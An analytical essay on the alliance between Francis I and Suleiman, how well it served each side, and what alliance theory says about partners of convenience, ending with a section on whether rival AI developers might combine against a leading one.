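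Nobody commanded both forces. Ursu writes that the fleet the sultan promised early in 1542 was to be under Polin's command, and in 1543 Suleiman told Barbarossa to listen to the king's instructions. In practice Barbarossa decided what to do, while Polin travelled back and forth to a king hundreds of miles away. When Suleiman led his own army to Albania in 1537, no French envoy could have given him orders. If plans went wrong, the allies had to negotiate again, and messages between them were slow.

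The allies also wanted different things from a victory. Francis wanted to rule Milan and Genoa, so he had reason to spare their people and buildings. Barbarossa's men expected plunder and captives, and a town that surrendered on terms gave them neither. Milan was also too far inland for galleys to attack, so the fleet could help Francis take it only by capturing Genoa or keeping Charles's troops busy on the coast. Suleiman's main aim was Hungary, where Francis had no army.

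Finally, an ally who failed to do his part faced few consequences. Suleiman threatened to cut off Rincon's head in 1540 and was angry again after Crépy in 1544, but both times he kept up relations with France because Charles was still his enemy and he had no better partner in the west. Francis was in the same position when the Ottomans failed to come in 1542. Each ruler could expect the other to forgive him, which made it easier to put his own plans first.

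### How the campaign of 1541 was lost

The exchange between Francis and Suleiman in the winter of 1540–41 shows how these delays added up. The dates for events in Constantinople from February to May 1541 come from the reports of Ferdinand's envoy Laski, which Ursu used. Most of the other dates come from French letters and records.

- October 1540: Charles gave Milan to his son. Francis then wrote to the sultan to ask for two hundred galleys.
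- 28 November: Rincon left Constantinople for France before the king's letter arrived.
- 11 February 1541: Laski reported that he had learned of the letter. Francis had asked the sultan not to believe anyone who said that he had made peace with the emperor.
- 5 March: Rincon reached the French court.
- 13 March: Laski reported the sultan's answer, which was that he would rather wait for Rincon to come back. Four days later he wrote that Barbarossa was very unhappy because the sultan had forbidden him to arm the fleet.
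- 13 May: Nicoletto arrived with a secret letter in the king's own hand.
- June: Suleiman at last told Barbarossa to get the fleet ready.
- 1 July: Rincon, who had left the court on 8 May, had only reached Rivoli, near Turin.

Habsburg agents killed Rincon two days later, but it was already too late in the year for a naval campaign. His earlier journey from Constantinople to Venice had taken 47 days. At the same pace, and allowing a week to travel from Rivoli to Venice, he would have reached Constantinople in late August. If the Ottoman fleet had sailed the next day and taken three months, as it did in 1543, it would have reached Marseille in late November.

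Distance explains only part of the delay. Suleiman had the request by March at the latest, and if he had acted on it, Barbarossa might have reached Provence that summer. But he did not trust a letter from a king who had abandoned him in 1538, and he wanted to hear from Rincon, whom he knew. Rincon took more than three months to reach France and another two to leave it.

### Vienna, 1529

Between Pavia and the death of Francis, Suleiman led five campaigns into Hungary or Austria, in 1526, 1529, 1532, 1541 and 1543. France was also fighting Charles in earnest only in 1529 and 1543. In the other years, Charles might have to spend money in the east, but Francis had no large army in the field to take advantage of it.

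Suleiman set out in May 1529 and besieged Vienna in September. The siege lasted only three weeks because his supply lines were too long. The imperial diet sent troops to defend the city, but Charles stayed in Italy, where he was fighting France's allies. According to Tracy, he feared that if an enemy took Milan or Genoa, he would lose the connection between his northern and southern lands. He wrote to Ferdinand that keeping the French out of Italy mattered more than saving Vienna.

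Francis and Suleiman put pressure on Charles in parallel, but this helped Suleiman more than Francis. The war in Italy kept Charles there even when the Ottomans threatened Vienna. Francis may have gained something in the peace settlement. When he signed the Treaty of Cambrai in August, the Ottoman army had been marching for nearly three months, and Charles let him keep Burgundy. Charles had recently been winning in Italy, so the danger in the east is a plausible reason for his moderation. But both sides were also exhausted, and Francis was paying a huge ransom for his sons.

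### The army of 1532 and the standstill at Nuremberg

Suleiman got much more of Charles's attention in 1532. Tracy writes that a flotilla brought 80,000 Spanish and imperial troops down the Danube. By then Suleiman had lost too much time at Güns, and the autumn rains made him turn back. When Charles learned that there would be no battle, he wanted to leave for Italy at once, but his advisers persuaded him that honour required him at least to enter Vienna.

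Charles also had to make a concession to the German Protestants to raise this army. Their princes and cities had formed the Schmalkaldic League in 1531 to defend themselves against a Catholic attack, and Tracy notes that they worried about what the Habsburgs might do with an army. By modern accounts, Charles agreed at Nuremberg in July 1532 to suspend the lawsuits against them over religion and church property, and to leave them in peace until a Church council met. In return, they helped pay for and man the army against the Turks.

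*Süleyman the Magnificent Scares the West into Rising* (2007), a blog post about Diarmaid MacCulloch's history of the Reformation, reports his view that the need to fight the Ottomans forced Catholic rulers to compromise with Protestants. The result was some toleration, which nobody had wanted, since the Protestants would have preferred to rule.

The standstill limited what Charles could do in Germany, but Francis can take little credit for it, since he had wanted the attack to fall on Italy and was at peace with Charles that year. In the short term the campaign even strengthened the emperor, because the Protestants sent men to fight for him, as Francis had feared they would. It hurt Charles only later, by giving the Protestant states more years to organise and grow.

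### Hungary, 1541–43

The Habsburgs suffered their worst losses in Hungary. After John Zapolya died in July 1540, Ferdinand sent an army to besiege Buda, which Zapolya's widow Isabella was holding for her infant son. She held out until Ottoman troops arrived in 1541 and drove the besiegers away. Suleiman then took Buda and sent Isabella and the boy to Transylvania. Tracy puts the new Ottoman garrison at 2,000 janissaries (the sultan's salaried infantry) and 6,000 cavalry, with a fleet of gunboats. The garrison was only about 125 miles from Vienna.

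The loss cost the Habsburgs a great deal of money. For the first time, the imperial diet voted to send an army into Hungary, which lay outside the Empire. Representatives of all Ferdinand's lands met in Prague, also for the first time, and agreed to higher taxes. In 1542 an army of 50,000 besieged Pest, across the river from Buda, but ran out of supplies and had to give up. The next year the Ottomans took Esztergom and Székesfehérvár, where Hungary crowned its kings.

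Polin later claimed that the sultan's campaign had forced the Habsburgs to pay 60,000 soldiers on the Hungarian frontier. The army at Pest makes this number believable. But the Habsburgs raised that army in response to the fall of Buda, before Suleiman began the campaign he had agreed on with Polin, so the figure does not measure what the alliance achieved.

Ferdinand and the Germans, not Charles, also bore most of the cost. Ferdinand's ordinary income was about two million Venetian ducats a year, while the sultan collected ten million in 1527. Ferdinand badly needed his brother's help, but Charles often advised him to make peace on the best terms he could get. Because the two Habsburgs ruled separate lands, Charles could leave Ferdinand to lose ground in Hungary and keep his own troops for the war with France.

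According to *A masterclass in justification*, Charles received the French declaration of war on 20 August 1542 and prepared a speech telling the diet that he now had to defend himself and could not keep his promise to go to Hungary. This is direct evidence that the French attack helped the Ottomans, although the attack may have given Charles an excuse not to go. Tracy argues that Charles had his own reasons to avoid a big commitment in the east and had learned to answer Ferdinand's appeals vaguely. In 1545 Hungarian envoys thought Charles had promised them an army, but he instead sent an ambassador to negotiate with the sultan.

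Francis claimed that his war preparations in 1541, which Polin described to the sultan, had given the same help. He wrote to his ambassador in Venice that he had taken Charles's army "sur mes espaulles" (on his own shoulders). He was exaggerating, since Charles attacked Algiers that autumn, not France.

### How much would have happened anyway?

Suleiman had strong reasons of his own to fight in Hungary. Under Ottoman law he was its king after Mohács, and he had only lent the country to Zapolya. According to Ursu, even Rincon, the French ambassador, said that the sultan had planned before Zapolya's death to take Hungary and put one of his own sons on the throne. Rincon had every reason to tell his king that French influence had caused the war, so his statement is good evidence that it had not. Ferdinand's siege of Buda would almost certainly have brought the Ottomans back in 1541 without French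 diplomacy.

The alliance's effect on the campaign of 1543 is less certain. Suleiman had agreed with Polin to lead it in person, and without the prospect of France also fighting Charles, he might have sent a smaller army or left the campaign to the governor of Buda. But the Habsburgs had attacked Pest the year before, so he would probably have retaliated anyway.

The clearest effect of the alliance was at sea. Barbarossa had raided Italy and Spain long before he worked for Francis, but he could not have kept a fleet of 110 galleys in the western Mediterranean through the winter of 1543–44 without a port and bread from France. The fleet threatened Charles's own lands, which he could not leave his brother to defend. He had to pay for garrisons in Naples, Sicily and Spain, though the only figure for their cost is Polin's doubtful 200,000 écus a month.

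Charles was under pressure from both sides in 1544, after Esztergom had fallen and while an Ottoman fleet was at Toulon. He still invaded Champagne that summer with enough men to frighten Paris. By then the fleet had left, and the German princes were supporting him partly because the alliance had angered them, so we cannot say how large his army would have been without the alliance. Although the pressure did not prevent the invasion, it may have helped to keep him from continuing the war, since he was short of money and made peace in September without demanding Burgundy.

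The alliance also did Francis some good in Venice, which had joined Charles's league in 1538. When the Venetians needed peace with the sultan in 1540, Rincon suggested that Suleiman first make them promise to be friends of his friends and enemies of his enemies. They refused. Suleiman made peace on 2 October anyway, but told their envoy in public that he had done so only because the king of France had asked him to, and warned them not to help Charles defend Naples or Milan. These words were reported by French ambassadors, who wanted to take the credit, and Venice had little wish to fight for anyone. But when war broke out again in 1542, Venice stayed neutral, and Charles fought without the Venetian fleet that had been on his side at Preveza.

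### Iyigun's study of Ottoman and European wars

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns single campaigns. In *Luther and Suleyman*, the economist Iyigun (2008) looked for a general pattern by comparing Ottoman wars with other European conflicts from 1401 to 1700. He wanted to know whether Ottoman attacks made Christian states fight one another less and so helped Protestantism survive.

According to a review of his later book, *War, Peace, and Prosperity in the Name of God*, he argues that rulers had crushed earlier heresies, but in the sixteenth century defence against the Ottomans left them without enough resources to suppress the Protestants.

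The *Chapter 6 Appendix* to that book sets out a version of the test. It takes the wars recorded in Peter Brecke's catalogue of violent conflicts, counts how many began in each of the 250 years from 1451 to 1700, and uses a Poisson regression, a method suited to small counts. In simplified form, the equation is:

log (expected new European wars) = a + b × (Ottoman wars in Europe) + c × (year) + d × (year × Ottoman wars in Europe) + controls

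The controls include Ottoman wars outside Europe, population and the number of European wars the year before. Iyigun found that b was negative (−0.562 in his simplest version), meaning that Ottoman attacks went with fewer new wars among Europeans, and that d was positive (0.0029 in the same version), meaning that this effect faded over time. Around 1500, one more Ottoman war in Europe went with about 25 per cent fewer new wars among Europeans. The effect disappeared around 1593, or around 1578 in another version.

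These numbers fit if the equation counts years from 1400, in which case the effect had already shrunk to about 16 per cent in 1532 and 14 per cent in 1543. Since about 1.5 new wars began each year, one more Ottoman war in 1543 would have been associated with only about 0.2 fewer new wars. According to the published article, Ottoman activity also reduced the number of longer-running conflicts by more than 15 per cent, and each Ottoman–European engagement shortened conflicts among Europeans by more than half.

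The results for wars between Catholics and Protestants are weaker. The appendix gives a reduction of 25 to 40 per cent, but in three of its six regressions the main effect is not statistically significant, even at the 10 per cent level. The only war in its list that began while Francis was alive is the one Charles fought against the Schmalkaldic League in 1546 and 1547. That war fits Iyigun's explanation, because Charles obtained a truce with the sultan before he attacked the Protestants, but a single case is weak evidence.

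The size of the effect also depends on how Iyigun measures it. An earlier draft, *Ottoman Conquests and European Ecclesiastical Pluralism* (2006), put the reduction in European conflicts at about 45 per cent for 1451 to 1600. All these estimates count a small revolt and a great war equally. They also cannot rule out that sultans timed their attacks in response to events among the Christians, although the controls may reduce that problem.

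Iyigun's draft treats Francis as an exception because he cooperated with the Ottomans instead of joining other Christians against them, and it was not designed to test the alliance. Its main result is that Ottoman attacks generally made Christians stop fighting one another. If so, the attacks made it harder for Francis to find allies against Charles, as he discovered in Germany in 1532 and at Speyer in 1544. They helped him only to the extent that they protected the German Protestants, who kept Charles busy for much of his reign.

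### What historians have concluded

Earlier historians held that the alliance failed, and often that it deserved to fail. Witzel complains that they treated it as an aberration outside normal European politics. He says that Roger Merriman, Suleiman's biographer, gave Francis no credit for any long-term plan, and that Dorothy Vaughan called the alliance a betrayal of European interests. It is hard to dispute that the joint operations failed, but judging the alliance only by Nice and Corfu misses the effects of the wars the allies fought separately.

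Ursu gave the alliance more credit. He admitted that Francis never got Milan or Genoa, but argued that the alliance let him hold Charles's forces in check and kept France a great power. He also claimed that it had freed Europe from Charles's tyranny, that Ottoman arms had saved the Reformation, and that France's leading position in eastern trade and religion dated from this time.

The most defensible of these claims is that the alliance held Charles in check. Francis signed away Burgundy in 1526, kept it in 1529, held on to Turin in 1538, and in 1544 obtained a promise of either Milan or the Low Countries for his son. The terms got better as the alliance developed. However, Francis made the first of these treaties as a prisoner, so the next was bound to be better, and Henry VIII's war on France strengthened Charles in 1544. Bourrilly concluded that France was saved without the Turks when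 Provence was invaded in 1536, and the same applies to the invasion of Champagne, so the evidence does not support the claim that the alliance saved France.

The claim about the Reformation is partly right. Suleiman's campaigns gave Charles reason to put off a war with the Protestants, but most of those campaigns would have happened without the alliance. Ursu also thought that Francis might have won Milan if he had followed Rincon's advice and ignored Montmorency. This is plausible for 1537, when a French army in Lombardy would have faced a divided enemy. It is less convincing for 1544, when Francis wanted to fight but had no money.

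Christine Isom-Verhaaren mainly revises how historians understand the alliance. In his review of *Allies with the Infidels*, Vatin explains that she wanted to show how the French and Ottomans of the time saw it, and why later historians found it shameful. She presents the campaign of 1543–44 as the result of years of cooperation and insists that the Ottomans were not French puppets. She also argues that Provence did not suffer from the fleet's winter at Toulon and that the Ottomans paid for what they took. This is too favourable, given the town's damaged olive trees and tax relief. She also finds that the French could not use the fleet, so it is hard to see how they profited from it as much as she says.

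Witzel makes the largest claim, that the alliance brought other states into the first modern European balance of power. The kings of France and the sultans certainly maintained the alliance as a regular part of their policy against the Habsburgs. It is less clear that they contained Charles. He lost little to Francis, and Ferdinand lost Hungarian territory mainly because Suleiman wanted it.

### Henry II's campaigns

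Francis's son Henry II had some advantages his father lacked. He inherited Francis's diplomatic contacts, had the experienced Polin to command his galleys, and had German Protestant princes on his side in 1552.

In 1552 the Habsburgs faced the alliance's best example of simultaneous French and Ottoman pressure. The German princes rose against Charles while Henry occupied Metz, Toul and Verdun. In Hungary, the Habsburgs had recently persuaded Isabella to give up Transylvania. Suleiman responded by sending an army, which took Temesvár, and he made the city the centre of a second Ottoman province. According to modern accounts, Ferdinand needed the princes' help against this army and pressed his brother Charles to accept their terms. Charles had to make peace with the Protestants in Germany before he could march against Henry at Metz. But here too Suleiman was reacting to events in Transylvania,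 and he would probably have sent the army without a French request.

At sea the old problems returned. In 1551 an Ottoman fleet took Tripoli in North Africa from the Knights of St John, which hurt Charles but gained Henry no territory. In August 1552 the Ottomans defeated Doria near the island of Ponza, between Rome and Naples. The Ottoman fleet was supposed to meet Polin's galleys for an attack on Naples, but Polin arrived too late. He followed the fleet east and spent the winter at Chios, much as Saint-Blancard had done in 1537.

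The allies did better in Corsica in 1553. The island belonged to Genoa and lay close to the sea route between Spain and Italy, so its loss would threaten Charles's communications. Turgut brought the Ottoman fleet, and this time the French had troops ready on the coast of Tuscany, together with Corsican exiles who knew the island and could win support there. They landed in August and within weeks had taken Bastia, Saint-Florent and Bonifacio, though Genoa kept Calvi.

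Unlike at Nice, the French had brought enough soldiers to hold what they took. But the Ottomans still wanted plunder, and Turgut quarrelled with the French over payment for Bonifacio, whose garrison had surrendered on terms. He left in the autumn, and without his ships the French could not stop Doria from landing an army and recovering Saint-Florent. An Ottoman fleet came back in 1555, but the allies failed to take Calvi or recover Bastia.

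Henry also had to compete with Persia for the sultan's attention. In 1554 Suleiman was leading his army across Anatolia to Tabriz, a march that Tracy puts at 1,150 miles, so he could not pressure Ferdinand in person. In 1558 another Ottoman fleet sacked Ciutadella in Minorca but did little for the French.

In 1559 Henry made peace with Charles's son Philip at Cateau-Cambrésis. He kept Metz, Toul and Verdun, which he had occupied by agreement with the German princes, and gave Corsica back to Genoa.

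## When do states ally with partners they despise, and how do such alliances perform?

Suleiman was what political scientists call an ally of convenience, a partner that a state accepts only because of a shared enemy, despite hostility over belief or interest. Such alliances are fairly common. In 1833 the Ottoman Empire allied with Russia because it badly needed help against Egypt. The two empires had already fought at least ten wars, and they fought three more over the next 81 years, according to Niou and Zeigler's *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (2019).

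The main theories about these alliances rest mostly on twentieth-century cases, so the alliance between Francis and Suleiman is a useful independent test of them.

### Does a shared threat outweigh belief?

In *The origins of alliances* (1987), Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states were more likely to ally against a threatening power than to side with it. Shared ideology mattered relatively little. In his account, threat depends on distance and intentions as well as strength, so a strong neighbour that wants a state's land is more dangerous to it than an equally strong state far away.

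On this theory Francis chose correctly, because Charles was his neighbour and wanted his land. Suleiman was at least as powerful, but he was on the other side of Europe and wanted nothing that belonged to France. The theory also explains why Sigismund of Poland and the German princes chose differently. They lived much closer to the Ottoman army and feared it more than they feared Charles. Francis, Sigismund and the princes were all Christians, so distance from Suleiman is a better guide to their choices than religion.

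Both sides had precedents for the alliance. Isom-Verhaaren points out in *Allies with the Infidels* that the Italian states had used the Ottomans in their own quarrels before Francis wrote to Constantinople. *Christian Allies of the Ottoman Empire* traces such cooperation back to the early fourteenth century, when the Ottoman state was just emerging.

Walt's theory explains the timing less well. Francis sought alliances with Poland and Hungary before he sent anyone to the sultan, and in 1538 he made peace with Charles, although Charles was no weaker or further away than before.

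### When belief gets in the way

Mark Haas tried to explain why states delay allying with ideological enemies. In the 1930s, for example, Britain and France both feared Nazi Germany but failed to ally with the Soviet Union against it. In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* (2021), and at greater length in *Frenemies*, Haas argues that a shared threat gives ideological enemies a reason to ally, while their beliefs discourage it. In his account, which effect is stronger depends on how vulnerable each government is at home and how far apart the states are in ideology.

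Haas calls a government vulnerable if an ally's ideas might catch on among its own people. Eryashev and Makarycheva (2022), in *Враг моего врага* ("My enemy's enemy"), a Russian review of Haas's book, summarise his example of British and French conservatives, who feared that a pact with Moscow would spread communism. The French right had no such worry about tsarist Russia before 1914. It even used the Russian alliance against socialists at home, telling voters that a left-wing government would endanger it.

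Francis was in a similar position to the French right of 1914. He feared Protestantism, and hardly anyone in France was likely to become a Muslim because the king had received an Ottoman envoy. When Ottoman envoys came to Paris in 1534, their escort took them past pyres meant for Protestant heretics, according to History News Network's *Noel Malcolm's new book Useful Enemies centers on learning from the Turks*. By Haas's reasoning, the sultan was a safer ally for Francis than the German Protestants, whose ideas were already spreading in France. This may also explain why later French kings kept the alliance during their civil wars. They were very vulnerable at home to Protestants and Spain rather than to Islam, and *Franco-Ottoman Diplomacy during the French Wars of Religion, 1559-1610* finds that they wanted Ottoman help to keep Spain from intervening.

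Haas's argument about ideological distance fits Francis less well. He compares three states: the one making the choice, its possible ally and the aggressor. If the first state is closer in belief to the aggressor than to the possible ally, joining the aggressor looks attractive. Mussolini drew closer to Britain and France when Hitler tried to take Austria in 1934, but by 1936 he had decided he had more in common with Hitler. Saudi Arabia's ties with the United States in the Cold War are the opposite case, since the Saudis found Soviet communism more alien than American democracy.

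Charles and Francis were both Catholics, so Haas would expect Francis to settle with Charles. Francis tried to between 1538 and 1540, and Montmorency wanted him to all along. Ideological distance therefore explains why Francis wavered, but not why he spent far more of his reign opposing Charles. Haas's theory could explain this if Charles's claim to lead Christendom threatened a French king more than the sultan's beliefs did, but then almost any choice would fit the theory. Eryashev and Makarycheva make the related criticism that ideology and perceptions are very hard to measure.

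Haas also observes that aggressors often stress ideology on purpose, to split their opponents. Charles's letters from Paris in 1540 are an example.

### Bargaining with an ally of convenience

*Strange Bedfellows* (Resnick, 2010) tries to explain why the United States often bargained badly within its alliances with unsavoury partners, even though it was much stronger than most of them. It examines American support for Saddam Hussein's Iraq during its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988.

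Resnick argues that congressional limits on what a president can concede weaken his bargaining position when the partner is unpopular, although some theorists expect such limits to help him demand more from the other side. YU News' *Resnick Publishes Essay in International Security* explains that American leaders had to stop opponents at home from wrecking the policy, so they overlooked the ally's wrongdoing and exaggerated its cosmetic concessions. In his later book, *Allies of Convenience* (2019), Resnick finds that American leaders bargained harder with Britain during the Korean War because an alliance with a democracy caused no outcry.

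Resnick's theory does not predict that Francis would bargain badly, because he had no legislature to answer to. He still got less than he wanted, but this is more likely because he needed the sultan's galleys and had nowhere else to get them. His agents nevertheless behaved much as Resnick describes, though they were trying to satisfy foreign courts more than the French. Polin ignored what Barbarossa did at Policastro, and Jean de Monluc praised the Ottoman fleet's mercy.

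### Abandonment and entrapment

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder 1984) describes two dangers that every ally faces. One is abandonment, in which the partner fails to act as promised or makes a separate peace. The other is entrapment, being dragged into a partner's war over something the state does not care about. A firm commitment makes abandonment less likely, because the partner has more reason to stay, but it makes entrapment more likely. If a state is conciliatory toward the enemy, its ally may suspect a deal.

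Snyder thought the dilemma was worse with several great powers, as before 1914, than with two, because with several an ally can change sides. Sixteenth-century Europe had at least three powers that could do so, counting England, and Francis and Suleiman had kept their promises vague. Snyder would therefore expect little entrapment and much abandonment, which is roughly what happened. Francis made a separate peace in 1529, 1538 and 1544. The nearest thing to entrapment came in 1537, when Suleiman attacked Venice, but Saint-Blancard kept his galleys out of the attack.

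Deserting a despised ally may also do less harm to a state's other alliances. Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that a state that abandons one ally does not necessarily lose the trust of the others, because allies who fear a wider war may welcome the desertion. He is writing about the United States, but the point fits Francis. The pope had worked for the peace of 1538, and most Christian governments would have welcomed a permanent break between Francis and the sultan.

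### Why two allies can be weaker than one enemy

Allies who do not betray each other may still contribute too little to the fighting. In Niou and Zeigler's mathematical model, three states divide their resources between fighting and everything else. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources committed to fighting. When two of the states ally, each is tempted to leave the fighting to the other, since both benefit if the enemy loses.

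If two allies and their enemy start with equal resources, then in the basic version of the model the allies together spend 16/81 of the total on fighting and the enemy spends 20/81. The allies' chance of winning is therefore 16 in 36, or 44 per cent, even though they own twice as much as their enemy. Each ally spends about 30 per cent of what it has, while the enemy spends 74 per cent.

Niou and Zeigler then add rivalry between the allies to the model. They find, surprisingly, that allies who expect to fight each other later arm early, so they contribute more to the present war and are more likely to win it. Their alliance is also more likely to break up.

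This probably doesn't describe Francis and Suleiman, who shared no border and had little reason to expect a war with each other. Each feared that the other would make a separate peace with Charles, and that fear made Suleiman hold back his fleet in the spring of 1541. The basic version of the model fits them better.

### How often do allies keep their promises?

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, found that states did what their alliance treaties required 74.5 per cent of the time. Earlier researchers thought that states joined their allies' wars only about 25 per cent of the time, but the paper points out that many treaties apply only against a particular enemy or in a particular region, and that some do not require anyone to fight. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, which uses commitments from 1816 to 1944, gives a similar figure and finds that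 states often broke their word after their power or policymaking process had changed.

Later studies found that states kept their alliance commitments less often. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to 1816–2003 and found a rate of only 50 per cent, with a sharp difference between the earlier and later years. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, likewise reports that recent studies find a low rate. All these averages mix allies who trusted each other with allies who did not. They also leave out alliances so reliable that no enemy dared to attack.

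States sometimes ally with ideological enemies, and allies sometimes come into conflict with each other. Haas's book lists, in separate appendices, the ideological enemies that became formal allies of the United States and of the Soviet Union between 1947 and 1989. Niou and Zeigler cite a count of 135 militarised conflicts between allied states from 1816 to 2001. *The Ideological Peace* (2026), a preprint, reports that people tend to find countries that share their own left-wing or right-wing views less threatening, but this is evidence about opinion, not treaties.

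Shared views on foreign policy seem to matter more when the ally is weak. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes a study by Leeds and her co-authors of alliances and disputes from 1816 to 2000. They found that a state whose ally held different views on foreign policy needed that ally to be militarily strong to deter attack. States in alliances with high military coordination were also 23 per cent less likely to become targets of a militarised dispute than those in alliances with low coordination. Francis had a strong ally but coordinated very little with him in peacetime, and Charles invaded France in 1536 and 1544.

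The estimates that allies keep their word between half and three-quarters of the time cannot be applied to Suleiman's promises to Francis, because the data begin in 1816, when European governments had foreign ministries and usually wrote their treaties down. Francis and Suleiman relied partly on spoken promises, and it is hard to say whether a ruler broke an agreement that has no text. Under Leeds's method, Francis's absence from Italy in 1537 might not count as a violation, because no surviving treaty obliged him to be there. Sixteenth-century promises also depended much more on one ruler staying alive, and letters were so slow that an ally could break a promise without meaning to.

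### An invented example

*International reputation and alliance portfolios* raises the question of why a modern state would accept an unreliable ally. The small calculation below helps to answer it, using invented numbers that are not estimates about Francis.

A ruler thinks there is a chance *p* that a despised ally will act on time. If it does, he gains *G*. If it comes late or fights somewhere else, he still gains *D*, because the enemy has to divert troops. Either way he loses friends who hate the ally, at a cost of *C*. He should accept if:

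*pG* + (1 − *p*)*D* > *C*

| Ruler | *G* | *D* | *C* | Accepts if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, wants a new province | 40 | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Losing, wants to save his kingdom | 60 | 10 | 20 | 20% |
| Losing, with few friends left | 60 | 10 | 15 | 10% |

With a one-in-four chance of timely help, the secure ruler expects a gain of 17.5, which is less than the 20 he would lose, so he refuses. The losing ruler faces the same unreliable ally but accepts, because he needs help to survive and so expects a gain of 22.5. If most of his friends have already deserted him, he also has less to lose. After Pavia, Francis was much closer to the bottom row than the top.

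If the ally would have fought the enemy anyway, as Suleiman probably would have in Hungary in 1541, the ruler gets *D* without an alliance and should count only what the alliance adds. He should then accept if *p*(*G* − *D*) is greater than *C*. The secure ruler now needs a chance of 67 per cent, and the two losing rulers need 40 and 30 per cent. A ruler who credits the alliance with campaigns the Ottomans would have fought anyway will accept it too easily.

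The example also treats *p*, the chance of success, as fixed, although a ruler's own conduct affects it. In 1543 Francis wanted Milan more than rescue and could still lose the German princes' support, so he needed a good chance of success. He reduced that chance by failing to prepare for the Ottoman fleet's arrival.

### Britain and the Soviet Union, 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, promised help the same day. Niou and Zeigler recall his quip that if Hitler invaded hell, he would find something favourable to say about the Devil. Like Francis in 1525, Churchill had few allies, because France had fallen the year before and the United States was not yet in the war. Britain and the Soviet Union mostly fought the same enemy on separate fronts, and Stalin complained for years that the western landing in France, which came in June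 1944, was late. But in July 1941 the two allies had promised in writing not to make a separate peace, and neither did. Hitler was also trying to destroy the Soviet state, whereas Charles never threatened Suleiman's throne. Francis and Charles could always stop fighting and trade claims to Milan and Burgundy, but Churchill and Stalin had no comparable bargain to make with Hitler. Telegrams and regular convoys helped as well, and in August 1941 British and Soviet troops carried out a quick joint invasion of Iran.

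### The United States and China from 1971

Henry Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and Richard Nixon followed in February 1972. China and the Soviet Union were both communist, but they had quarrelled through the 1960s and fought on their border in 1969. The secrecy resembles that of Francis's early missions. The legal form is also similar, since Washington and Beijing never signed a treaty of alliance. They also helped each other mainly by dividing Soviet forces, because the Soviet Union had to keep large armies on the Chinese border as well as in Europe. Washington alienated friends when it broke off formal relations with Taiwan to recognise Beijing in 1979. Eryashev and Makarycheva stress how long China waited, and Haas treats the years from 1972 to 1979 as a delay that the Soviet threat alone cannot explain. Mao's death in 1976 fits his theory, because the leaders who followed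 were less afraid of American influence. The biggest difference from 1536–44 is that neither the United States nor China was at war with the Soviet Union. They had no joint campaign that depended on a fleet reaching a particular port by August, so they could be slow and suspicious without risking a defeat.

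## Could rival AI developers combine in the same way against a leader?

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete fiercely, but they also sell one another's products, lobby together and have begun to discuss slowing down together. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). For some of them to combine as Francis and Suleiman did, one developer would have to be so far ahead that the others feared it could dominate.

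### Is there a leader?

AI models rarely keep the lead for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which used Epoch's figures from the summer of 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch's list of record-setters has OpenAI's o3 followed by its o3-pro, so some of these changes were probably between models from the same company.

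In mid-September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee*, a page listing one researcher's findings. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead is worth about seven weeks of progress. The lead also varied by subject, with Astra setting a record in mathematics and Fable ahead in software engineering by 167 to 164.

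By November both companies had newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at the top of the index. OpenAI claimed that Astra beat Fable by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5 per cent of the cost per task. The scores are not quite comparable, because Astra's covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

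The index cannot show a company's lead in unreleased models. In late July 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had produced advances on ten major open problems in mathematics, weeks before customers could use the model. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune their models to do well on particular tests. Francis knew which provinces Charles held, but an AI company has to guess what unreleased models its rivals have.

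Other gaps are wider. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas a closed model stays on its owner's computers. In October 2026 Epoch found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. Countries differ even more in computing power. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives the United States about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in May 2025 and China 15 per cent. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

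No company therefore clearly fits the definition of a leader, but the United States comes much closer. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said in Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* that a single dominant company, which did not yet exist, would be a bigger concern than the constant changes at the top.

### Pooling resources to catch up

Rivals could combine by sharing research or compute until they caught up. The clearest plan of this kind, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), is for governments. It is openly aimed at the two leading countries, and proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers", jointly build advanced models so that they don't have to depend on American or Chinese ones.

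Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so several countries can split a cost that none could afford alone. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest group of chips will cost $20.6 billion. The countries would also pool expert-labelled data and try to bring researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

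Their own figures also show how far the partners are behind. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 H100 chips (a standard Nvidia processor), while the other G7 countries combined had 79,000, about 7 per cent of the American total. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, and has committed over €20 billion. But by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic alone was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, by Epoch's estimate, and its spending was growing fourfold each year.

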